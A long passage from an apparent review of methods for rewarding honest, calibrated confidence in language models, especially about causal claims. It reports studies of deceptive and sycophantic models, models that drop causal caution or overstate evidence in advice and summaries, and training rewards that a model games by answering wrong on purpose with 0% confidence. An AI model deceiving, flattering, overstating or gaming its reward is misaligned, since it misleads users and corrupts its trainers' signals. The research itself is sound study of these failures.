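Suppose two reviewers study whether a programme raised attendance. Half of such programmes work, and each reviewer independently reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. The two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Before hearing from either of them, an observer gives a 50% chance that the second reviewer will say "yes". If the first says "yes", this rises to 68%. The first reviewer's payment is the logarithm of the probability given to the second reviewer's actual answer, minus what it would have been without the first reviewer's report:

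payment if they agree = ln(0.68 / 0.50) = 0.31

payment if they disagree = ln(0.32 / 0.50) = −0.45

A first reviewer who reports honestly has an expected reward of 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. The expected reward is −0.07 for a reviewer who always says "yes" without reading, and −0.21 for one who reports the opposite of what they concluded. Honesty is therefore the best choice as long as the second reviewer is honest too.

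In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply this to language models. A small model takes the observer's place and estimates how much one model's written answer helps predict another's. They prove that if all the models share the same beliefs about how answers are related, answering honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher expected reward. A weaker version of this result holds when those beliefs differ, provided the set of models is large and varied enough.

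They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 on subjects from mathematics to law. The second round of training didn't use the correct answers, but it recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the observer, SmolLM-135M, was about one-sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

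In another experiment, the results depended heavily on the observer. Qiu and colleagues measured how strongly each score correlated with whether an answer was correct, using answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of observer or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
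| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They point out that such correlations are low even for good scores, because an answer is simply right or wrong. That doesn't explain why the correlation changes sign. With the largest observer, higher-scoring answers were more often wrong. They say small observers work better because a weak model can't solve the question itself and so relies more on the answer it is given.

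Results also varied by subject. Averaged over each subject, scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Causal claims about policy seem closer to the subjects where the method worked poorly, though nobody has run this test on them.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

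*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of people say yes, and they expect 95% of people to agree with them. The 20% who correctly say no know that the mistake is common, and predict that 80% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share |
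|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 92% |
| No | 20% | 8% |

"No" is more common than predicted, so picking the surprisingly popular answer gets this question right, while a majority vote gets it wrong. The truth serum uses the same idea to score respondents. It compares each answer's actual share with the geometric mean of its predicted shares, which is 0.918 for "yes" and 0.066 for "no". Saying "no" scores ln(0.20 / 0.066) = 1.11, and saying "yes" scores ln(0.80 / 0.918) = −0.14. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the shares. It is 0 for the informed minority, who predicted them exactly, and −0.14 for everyone else.

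In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used this payment as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from one model, each with an answer and a predicted percentage, and reinforced those with the highest rewards. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 questions that each included a user's opinion.

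On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Results were similar when the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead, with 5% of answers changing and 97% accuracy. Of four other small models, only Phi-3 improved significantly on this test, and the researchers had to choose its final version by hand.

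The truth serum may not work for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full truth serum did, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. Rewarding only surprising answers made the model give the same answer to everything. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain the first result, and they ran each experiment only once.

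Even if the theory is right, the reward can only bring out what the model already believes. All 64 responses come from the same model, and if they all give the same answer and predict it with full confidence, every response earns zero and the model learns nothing. Mytsyk and colleagues say that training a model with mistaken beliefs this way would preserve its mistakes. The percentage the model learns to predict is a forecast of how others will answer, not its confidence in the claim, so the model could be perfectly calibrated on that forecast and still be wrong about the cause of every recession.

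The method also needs accurate predictions of other respondents' answers. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes groups of models in which 80% privately opposed a policy. After a group discussion, dissenting models' estimates of the opposition averaged 66% for GPT-4o-mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7. An answer could then look surprisingly common just because the models had misread the discussion. Collecting answers and predictions before any discussion would avoid this particular problem.

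### When everyone makes the same mistake

Agreement justifies more confidence when the answers are more independent, but a unanimous answer doesn't show whether they are. Suppose five models each judge 70% of yes-or-no causal claims correctly. A unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

Shared mistakes can also raise the payments in peer prediction. Suppose the two reviewers stop investigating and repeat the conclusion of the best-known study of each programme, which is right only 60% of the time. They now agree every time, and once the observer has learned this, each earns ln(1 / 0.50) = 0.69 per claim, about ten times what they earned for independent work that was right 80% of the time. Training on this reward could teach models to repeat the best-known study instead of looking for its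 flaws.

Language models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because without an answer key nobody would know which model was best. Using models from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that model judges from different providers share about as many errors as judges from the same provider. It proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges whose errors are correlated.

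Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether cleverer ways of combining answers could overcome this. They took 25 answers per question from each of five open-weight models and combined them by majority vote, by stated confidence, by predicted popularity and by picking the "surprisingly popular" answer (the one given more often than predicted). No method was consistently more accurate than a single answer across four sets of questions. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, every method did about as well as chance. The models predicted one another's answers much better than they predicted the correct answers.

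The worst failure was on 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the answer that was less popular than predicted was right 80% of the time. This partly reflects the exam's design, since its creators had removed questions that leading models could answer. The other sets had 100 questions each, too few to rule out a gain of a few points.

In one experiment, researchers showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was correct. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge can't explain this, so some agreement between models on causal claims may also be unrelated to evidence.

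Agreement can work better on problems with a checkable chain of reasoning. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between models can select correct answers to reasoning problems better than a model trained to check each step, if the models' errors differ enough. But models can also agree on wrong answers when a problem looks unfamiliar. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. In a disguised version with the same logic, groups of models agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong. Agreement across reworded prompts did help to rank possible links in causal graphs, but it can't be read directly as a probability.

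To address the concern that peer prediction just rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated their tests with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. Scoring with small observers still favoured honest answers. But when at least two of four models were deceptive and the observer was Mistral-7B, the deceptive models received higher rewards. Using a smaller observer mostly prevented this. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that their reward is safer than a majority vote because it increases with surprise instead of agreement.

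Both replies mainly address dishonesty. In these experiments, the deceptive or sycophantic answers competed with answers from models that had often learned the truth. With a causal myth, every model may give the wrong answer without any deception. If they have all learned from the same confounded studies, the truth serum has no better-informed minority to find. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest adding outside information, such as search results, models trained on separate data, or a checker trained on claims with known answers. For causal claims, randomised trials could supply those answers and let researchers measure how often a unanimous answer is right, instead of assuming that the models' errors are independent.

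### Checking consistency

As with factual questions, logic can expose some bad probabilities about causal claims without an answer key. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a programme raised attendance and, asked separately, a 45% chance that it didn't. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%. Lowering both by 7.5 points reduces the total Brier penalty whatever the truth is:

| | Penalty for 70% and 45% | Penalty for 62.5% and 37.5% |
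|---|---|---|
| The programme raised attendance | 0.2925 | 0.2813 |
| It did not | 0.7925 | 0.7813 |

The improvement is 0.011 in both cases, so a scorer can prove that the first pair of answers is worse without knowing whether the programme worked. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that when a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, there is always another set with a better Brier score whatever the outcome.

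Causal claims allow further checks. If a model estimates that a programme raises girls' scores by six points on average and boys' by two, and there are equal numbers of each, its estimate for all pupils should be four points. If treatment A beats B by three points and B beats C by two, A should beat C by five in the same population. Another check is the limits given earlier on the share of patients a treatment helps. In a causal graph without loops, the probabilities that A directly causes B and that B directly causes A can't add up to more than 100%. A model that fails one of these checks has often answered a question about a different population or comparison.

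A model can pass these consistency checks and still be wrong or uninformative. A model that gives a causal myth a 95% chance of being true and a 5% chance of being false is consistent. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no claim and its opposite is also consistent, so rewarding consistency alone could teach a model to say nothing useful. The checks also don't detect confounding, since the misleading conditional forecasts in the earlier mask-mandate example satisfy all the rules of probability.

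## Causal confidence in ordinary prose

Models rarely attach a probability to a causal claim unless someone asks for one. They write that exercise "reduces" the risk of diabetes, or "may reduce" it, and readers judge from the wording how sure to be. A model that gives calibrated numbers on request can therefore still mislead most of its users through its wording.

### How wording carries strength

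Suppose a survey of 5,000 pupils finds that those who attend a homework club miss eight days of school a year on average, while the others miss eleven. A writer could describe this result with weaker or stronger claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Wording | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Attending a homework club was associated with fewer absences among the pupils surveyed. | The survey, if the gap is too large to be chance |
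| Homework clubs may reduce absences. | The survey, plus a reason to take an effect seriously, such as a gap that remains among pupils with similar attendance the year before |
| Homework clubs can reduce absences. | A randomised trial in some schools in which clubs lowered absences |
| Homework clubs reduce absences. | Consistent trials in many kinds of school, or other evidence strong enough to rule out the alternatives, as there is for smoking and lung cancer |

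The first sentence is a different claim from the others, not just a weaker one. A model could be 99% sure of the association and only 30% sure that the clubs cause it. The second sentence is about the cause, but "may" fits a probability of 10% as well as one of 60%, so the sentence is hard to disprove.

Readers don't distinguish these wordings as carefully as scientists intend. In *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people who read that X is "associated with an increased risk" of Y inferred that X causes Y. When they read "X is associated with Y", they inferred that Y causes X. The title of *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* suggests that offering a mechanism may strengthen the impression of causation.

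Models also learn from text that exaggerates causal claims. In *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), a team led by Petroc Sumner rated causal wording on a seven-step scale, from no statement to direct causal claims such as "drinking wine increases cancer risk". About a third of the press releases on correlational research made stronger causal claims than the journal articles. A later replication with almost the same title found similar rates and no sign that exaggerated press releases got more news coverage. In a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, researchers suggested edits to match the causal wording of press releases to the evidence. The share of news headlines that matched the evidence rose only from 52% to 56%.

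Scientists' papers have the same problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 185 claims from research on the inner workings of AI models and judged that about half allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported.

### Recognising causal wording

A model can't match its wording to the evidence if it can't tell the wordings apart. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested seven older open models on 18,366 sentences based on the conclusions of abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Five in six were paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini. The models had to label each sentence as direct causal, conditional causal (hedged, for example with "may"), correlational or stating no relationship.

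| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 24.8% | 0.07 |
| Pythia-7B | 25.1% | 0.13 |
| Pythia-12B | 23.1% | 0.15 |
| GPT-J-6B | 17.5% | 0.15 |
| Dolly-7B | 24.0% | 0.36 |
| Dolly-12B | 21.2% | 0.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Guessing at random among the four labels would be right about 25% of the time. Always answering "no relationship" would have been right for about 42% of the original sentences, and no model came close to that.

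Only the last three models, which the paper describes as trained to follow instructions, combined poor accuracy with high confidence. Qwen gave most of its answers more than 95% confidence. The Pythia models and GPT-J usually gave theirs 30% to 35%, so they were guessing but not overconfident. The clearest comparison is between Pythia-7B and Dolly-7B, because the Dolly models are Pythia models with instruction training added. Dolly-7B was about as accurate as Pythia-7B, but its calibration error was nearly three times as large.

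Half of the sentences came from abstracts in The Pile, a public collection of text that six of the models had been trained on, and half came from abstracts published later. Accuracy differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two halves. When the models had to pick an original sentence from among its paraphrases, they were right 24.8% of the time, which is about chance. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models lack causal understanding, not exposure to examples. But if a model is guessing, having seen the text before would not make it more accurate, and it may not remember the text anyway.

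The models were least certain about the hedged claims. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, averaged 1.28 for hedged claims and 1.15 for direct causal claims, out of a maximum of 1.39. Accuracy was 19% on hedged claims and 31% on direct ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that models struggle when causes depend on conditions or exceptions, but its labels mark only hedging, not conditions or exceptions. A hedged claim lies between the correlational and direct classes, so it is easy to confuse with either. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in programs that detect exaggeration, which failed most often when one text made a direct causal claim and the other a hedged one.

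These results are weak evidence about current models. The seven models tested date from 2021 to 2023, the largest has 12 billion parameters, and four had not been trained to follow instructions. The task also tests whether a model can classify a sentence's wording, not whether it can distinguish true claims from false ones.

### Caution that disappears from advice

Recent models can explain why a correlation may not be causal, but they often don't. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* gave six business scenarios with weak causal evidence to GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, employees wrote reports 40% faster after their firm adopted AI, but the firm had changed its workflow at the same time. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as the change in workflow.

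Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of responses were cautious when the prompt asked for an academic analysis, but only 7% to 18% were when it asked for management advice on the same figures. Nearly all of the cautious management responses came from the one scenario that asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, which asked for a recommendation or help presenting one, only 1 of 200 responses was cautious. After a request to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", the share of cautious responses rose to between 73% and 100%.

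The contrast comes partly from the prompts, because the academic version explicitly asked for a causal analysis. Opus 4.7 also graded all the responses, including its own, though its grades matched the researcher's on 90% of a sample of 50. Even so, a manager who asks for help with a presentation probably won't also ask for a causal analysis, and would have got almost no warning.

Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a similar gap on a non-causal question, whether a research idea has already been studied. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new ideas to be unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. Across 22 models given the same papers, more capable models judged more accurately but had larger gaps. Improving a model's causal judgement may therefore not make its prose better calibrated.

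Language models can also present correlations as causal when asked for lively writing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, asked three models for news headlines about 100 absurd correlations, such as one between Will Smith films and electricity generation in Kosovo. About a third of the headlines from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro were causal, compared with a smaller share of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models wrote causal headlines more often when the user wrongly described the finding as causal. Some headlines may have been jokes, since the prompt asked for catchy ones.

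### Overstatement in summaries

The best-known study of overstatement in models' summaries mostly concerns scope. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts and looked for three changes: from a statement about particular people to one about a whole category, from past to present tense, and from description to recommendation.

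Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated their conclusions in one of these broader forms. ChatGPT-4o's summaries did so in 65 to 80 cases, depending on the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in 24 to 39. Across the models, telling them not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for doctors.

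None of these figures is a rate of causal exaggeration, but some of the changes are causal as well, as the paper's examples show.

| Original | Model's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer | It "is associated" with less cancer | Scope |
| Coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them | Scope, since the original was already causal |
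| Each extra healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk | Scope and cause |

Of the paper's nine randomly chosen examples, only the diabetes summary, by ChatGPT-4o, clearly restates an association as a cause, and nine examples are too few to estimate how often this happens. Recommendations can also imply a causal claim, because advising people to adopt a diet makes little sense unless the diet works.

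The closest newer test covers systems that search the web and write long reports. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) had a model search each report's own sources for evidence for and against its main conclusions, then rate how far each conclusion went beyond that evidence. Depending on the question set, the model judged 23% to 32% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol to be materially overstated, compared with 45% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's flags in a sample. The rates also include claims that aren't causal.

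Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so the systems could easily have missed a study's limitations. Giving them the full documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

Some models may also favour strong wording as a matter of style. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked people and ChatGPT-5 how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment. Among people, 64% chose the version beginning "this study suggests that", and 6% chose the unqualified claim that it "is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified claim 52% of the time, often because it was clear and direct.

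### Turning words into scores

The crudest way to measure causal confidence in prose is to score individual words. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) gave 2 points to words such as "causes" and "increased", 1 to words such as "suggests" and "risk", and 0 to words such as "associated", then averaged the points in each text. By this measure, 39 of 61 press releases about a brain disease found in former athletes used stronger causal language than the papers' abstracts. But the standard cautious phrase "associated with an increased risk" averages 1 point, because each word is scored separately. The largest gap between a press release and its abstract came from a release with only one scored word.

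In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) instead had people rate how assertive 800 passages sounded and trained a model to predict the ratings. They found only a weak relationship between how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded and its internal certainty. Comparing the two can reveal prose that sounds more confident than the model is, but not whether the model's confidence is justified.

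To test calibration, each phrase needs a probability. A scorer might take "may reduce" to mean 45% and "reduces" to mean 95%, then compute a Brier score against an answer key. But people interpret the same hedge differently. Suppose 45% of the claims that a model words with "may reduce" are true. Half of its readers take the phrase to mean 30% and half take it to mean 60%. The average reading is 45%, so the phrase looks perfectly calibrated, yet every reader is off by 15 points. If p is the share of claims that are true and r is a reader's interpretation, then

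average of (r − p)² = (average r − p)² + variance of r

Here the first term is zero and the second is 0.15², or 0.0225. Choosing a better hedge can reduce only the first term, but stating a number can reduce the second.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

Another approach is to measure what readers come to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text make calibrated forecasts about related questions. The model writes a passage, a reader uses it to assign probabilities to a question's possible answers, and the logarithmic score of the reader's forecast determines the model's reward.

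"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" first had Llama 2 7B write many passages on each topic. Another model merged each topic's passages into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and Llama learned to imitate the results. The paper then trained Llama with a reward based on how well a reader could use its passages to forecast answers to related questions. These forecasts were better calibrated than forecasts based on passages from versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to biomedical questions and biographies.

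The questions were not specifically causal, but the method suits causal prose because it can penalise a true sentence that misleads. Suppose a model writes only that homework clubs are "associated with" fewer absences, and readers infer an 80% chance that a trial would find a benefit. If only 30% of such trials find one, the expected logarithmic penalty is 1.19. No list of hedges would detect this problem. If the model added that keener pupils may be more likely to join, readers could lower their estimate to 30%, which would reduce the penalty to 0.61.

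The result depends on the reader. In the 2026 survey by Peters and colleagues, psychologists and biomedical researchers found bare general claims less credible and less widely applicable than laypeople did. A sentence that leaves a doctor suitably unsure could therefore leave a patient overconfident. Using a language model as the reader is cheaper but adds its own bias. ChatGPT-5 rated the same claims as more credible than laypeople did, by about one point on a five-point scale. If ChatGPT-5 also made more confident forecasts than people after reading the same text, a model trained with it as the reader would learn to hedge more than people need.

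One way to reduce these differences is to state the causal claim and its probability separately from the association, for example "there is about a 30% chance that the clubs themselves reduce absences". Zyskind's results suggest that a template can get a model to do this reliably. Asking models to begin with their judgement raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because later sentences made the judgement unclear again. Filling a template with the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers raised the share to 92%.

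## Training experiments that reward calibrated confidence

Band and colleagues rewarded a model according to the forecasts that readers made from its text. A simpler approach is to have the model state a probability with each answer and to score that probability directly. Several research groups have done this since 2025, mostly with small open-weight models. The training usually makes a model much better calibrated on questions like those in its training set, and somewhat better on others. All the questions have recorded answers, and nobody designed these rewards for causal claims.

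### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

Developers often train reasoning models with RL that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0, so the model does best by always guessing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so sounding certain carries no penalty. After Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers, although only 63% were right.

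Their alternative is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier penalty from the reward for being right. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q²

= 2pq − q²

= p² − (q − p)².

For a given answer, the model does best by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right, which earns p² on average. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those chances earns an average of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Claiming 90% confidence in the first earns only 0.27.

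The reward for correct answers is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under RLCR, this strategy earns 0, which is less than the expected reward for any honest attempt with some chance of success. Other combinations of correctness reward and confidence penalty don't have this property. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt.

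| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | Correctness minus logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, a model whose chance of being right is below about 65% earns more by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At any stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer must not exceed the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for being right. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic penalty, it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite reward is large enough.

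A toy task confirmed that training with a logarithmic penalty can produce a model that is calibrated but useless at prediction. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. When trained with the Brier penalty, it predicted 34% of draws correctly. When trained with the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

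### RLCR's results

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both needed paragraphs, a third only one, and a third neither, so the model had to recognise when it lacked evidence. It wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a probability that the answer was correct.

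The tests used HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and six other sets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
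| Correctness reward, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA, while accuracy fell by one point. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward. But a constant forecast of 62% would have scored 0.24, so most of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall rather than from separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, expected calibration error was still large, at 0.21. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

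The reward improved calibration more than the written uncertainty analysis did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but more than halved the length of its responses.

Training on maths problems gave similar results. RLCR and the correctness reward both reached about 73% accuracy on maths tests, but ECE was 0.10 for RLCR and 0.26 for the correctness reward. On other subjects, ECE was 0.25 and 0.49 respectively. Adding a short round of imitation learning before RLCR improved calibration further but cut accuracy on other subjects to 44%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. One extra line in the prompt raised accuracy to 50%.

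The benefit varied between models. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 with the correctness reward and 0.09 with RLCR. For the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR lowered ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### Three related methods

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of deliberately wrong answers by having the model answer first. Training then treats that answer as fixed and uses the logarithmic score to adjust only how the model chooses a confidence from 0 to 10. The logarithmic penalty is safe here because the model can't gain by changing its answer, though the researchers cap the penalty to avoid infinite values.

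In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a quiz-question dataset. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe of the model's activations was just as well calibrated but had a lower AUROC, 0.82. Two Qwen models started with higher ECEs than Llama and ended at 0.13 for the larger model and 0.15 for the smaller.

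*ConfTuner*, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), fine-tunes a model directly on a Brier-score loss, without RL. After the model answers, the method reads the probability the model assigns to each possible confidence from 0% to 100%. The loss is the average of the Brier penalties for those confidences, weighted by their probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model has a 60% chance of writing "90%" and a 40% chance of writing "50%", the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.59. The model would minimise this loss by always choosing the confidence closest to its true chance of being right.

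ConfTuner needed only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one response to each, and four minutes of training on four GPUs. Across five sets of questions, the average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The training also affected how Llama expressed uncertainty in words. Li and colleagues asked it to do so and had GPT-4o convert the phrases into percentages. The average ECE of these percentages fell from 0.19 to 0.15 after training. The training used only numerical confidence, so numerical training may make prose a little better calibrated too, at least as GPT-4o interprets it.

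In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) based the reward on the user's tolerance for mistakes. Suppose a user wants an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −3 for a wrong answer, answering earns more on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right is above 75%. In general, for a threshold t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t).

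They first stated a random threshold in each prompt and trained the model to respect it, but the model refused about equally often at every threshold. It still refused to answer some questions when mistakes carried no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence, q, and calculated the reward it would earn at each threshold if it answered only when q was high enough. They rescaled the rewards to keep the penalties bounded. Averaging equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly RLCR's reward. The Brier penalty can therefore be interpreted as the average result across users with every level of tolerance for errors. Giving more weight to very low and very high thresholds leads to a logarithmic reward instead.

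Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths. On 100 very hard problems, its accuracy rose from 29% to 40% and its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90, while its smoothed ECE fell from 0.63 to 0.18. GPT-5 was far more accurate, at 68%, but its AUROC was only 0.71.

They also tested the trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and concluded that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects. The model's AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so it had learned something about which answers to doubt. But it was still far too confident in nearly all of them. It answered only 6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.46. Its Brier score was 0.34, while a constant forecast of 6% would have scored 0.05.

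### Rewards that teach a model to give up

When Damani and colleagues replaced the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one on HotpotQA, accuracy fell by less than three points and they saw no deliberately wrong answers. They concluded that such answers might be rare in practice. But Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that doubling the Brier penalty is enough to cause them on realistic questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs missing and measured its accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

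| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On the ordinary HotpotQA questions, though, the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy by only one point. Damani and colleagues also tested on questions with all the evidence present, where a habit of giving up on questions with missing evidence would be harder to see.

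On a set of difficult maths problems, the doubled Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty both reduced accuracy to almost zero, while RLCR's reward reduced it by one to two points. Weighting the logarithmic penalty at about 0.19 and keeping stated confidence between 0.5% and 99.5% can make it safe. With this weight, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. However, another reward that meets the theoretical conditions reduced accuracy on easy problems in the maths set from 53% to 33%. The proofs describe which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not find it.

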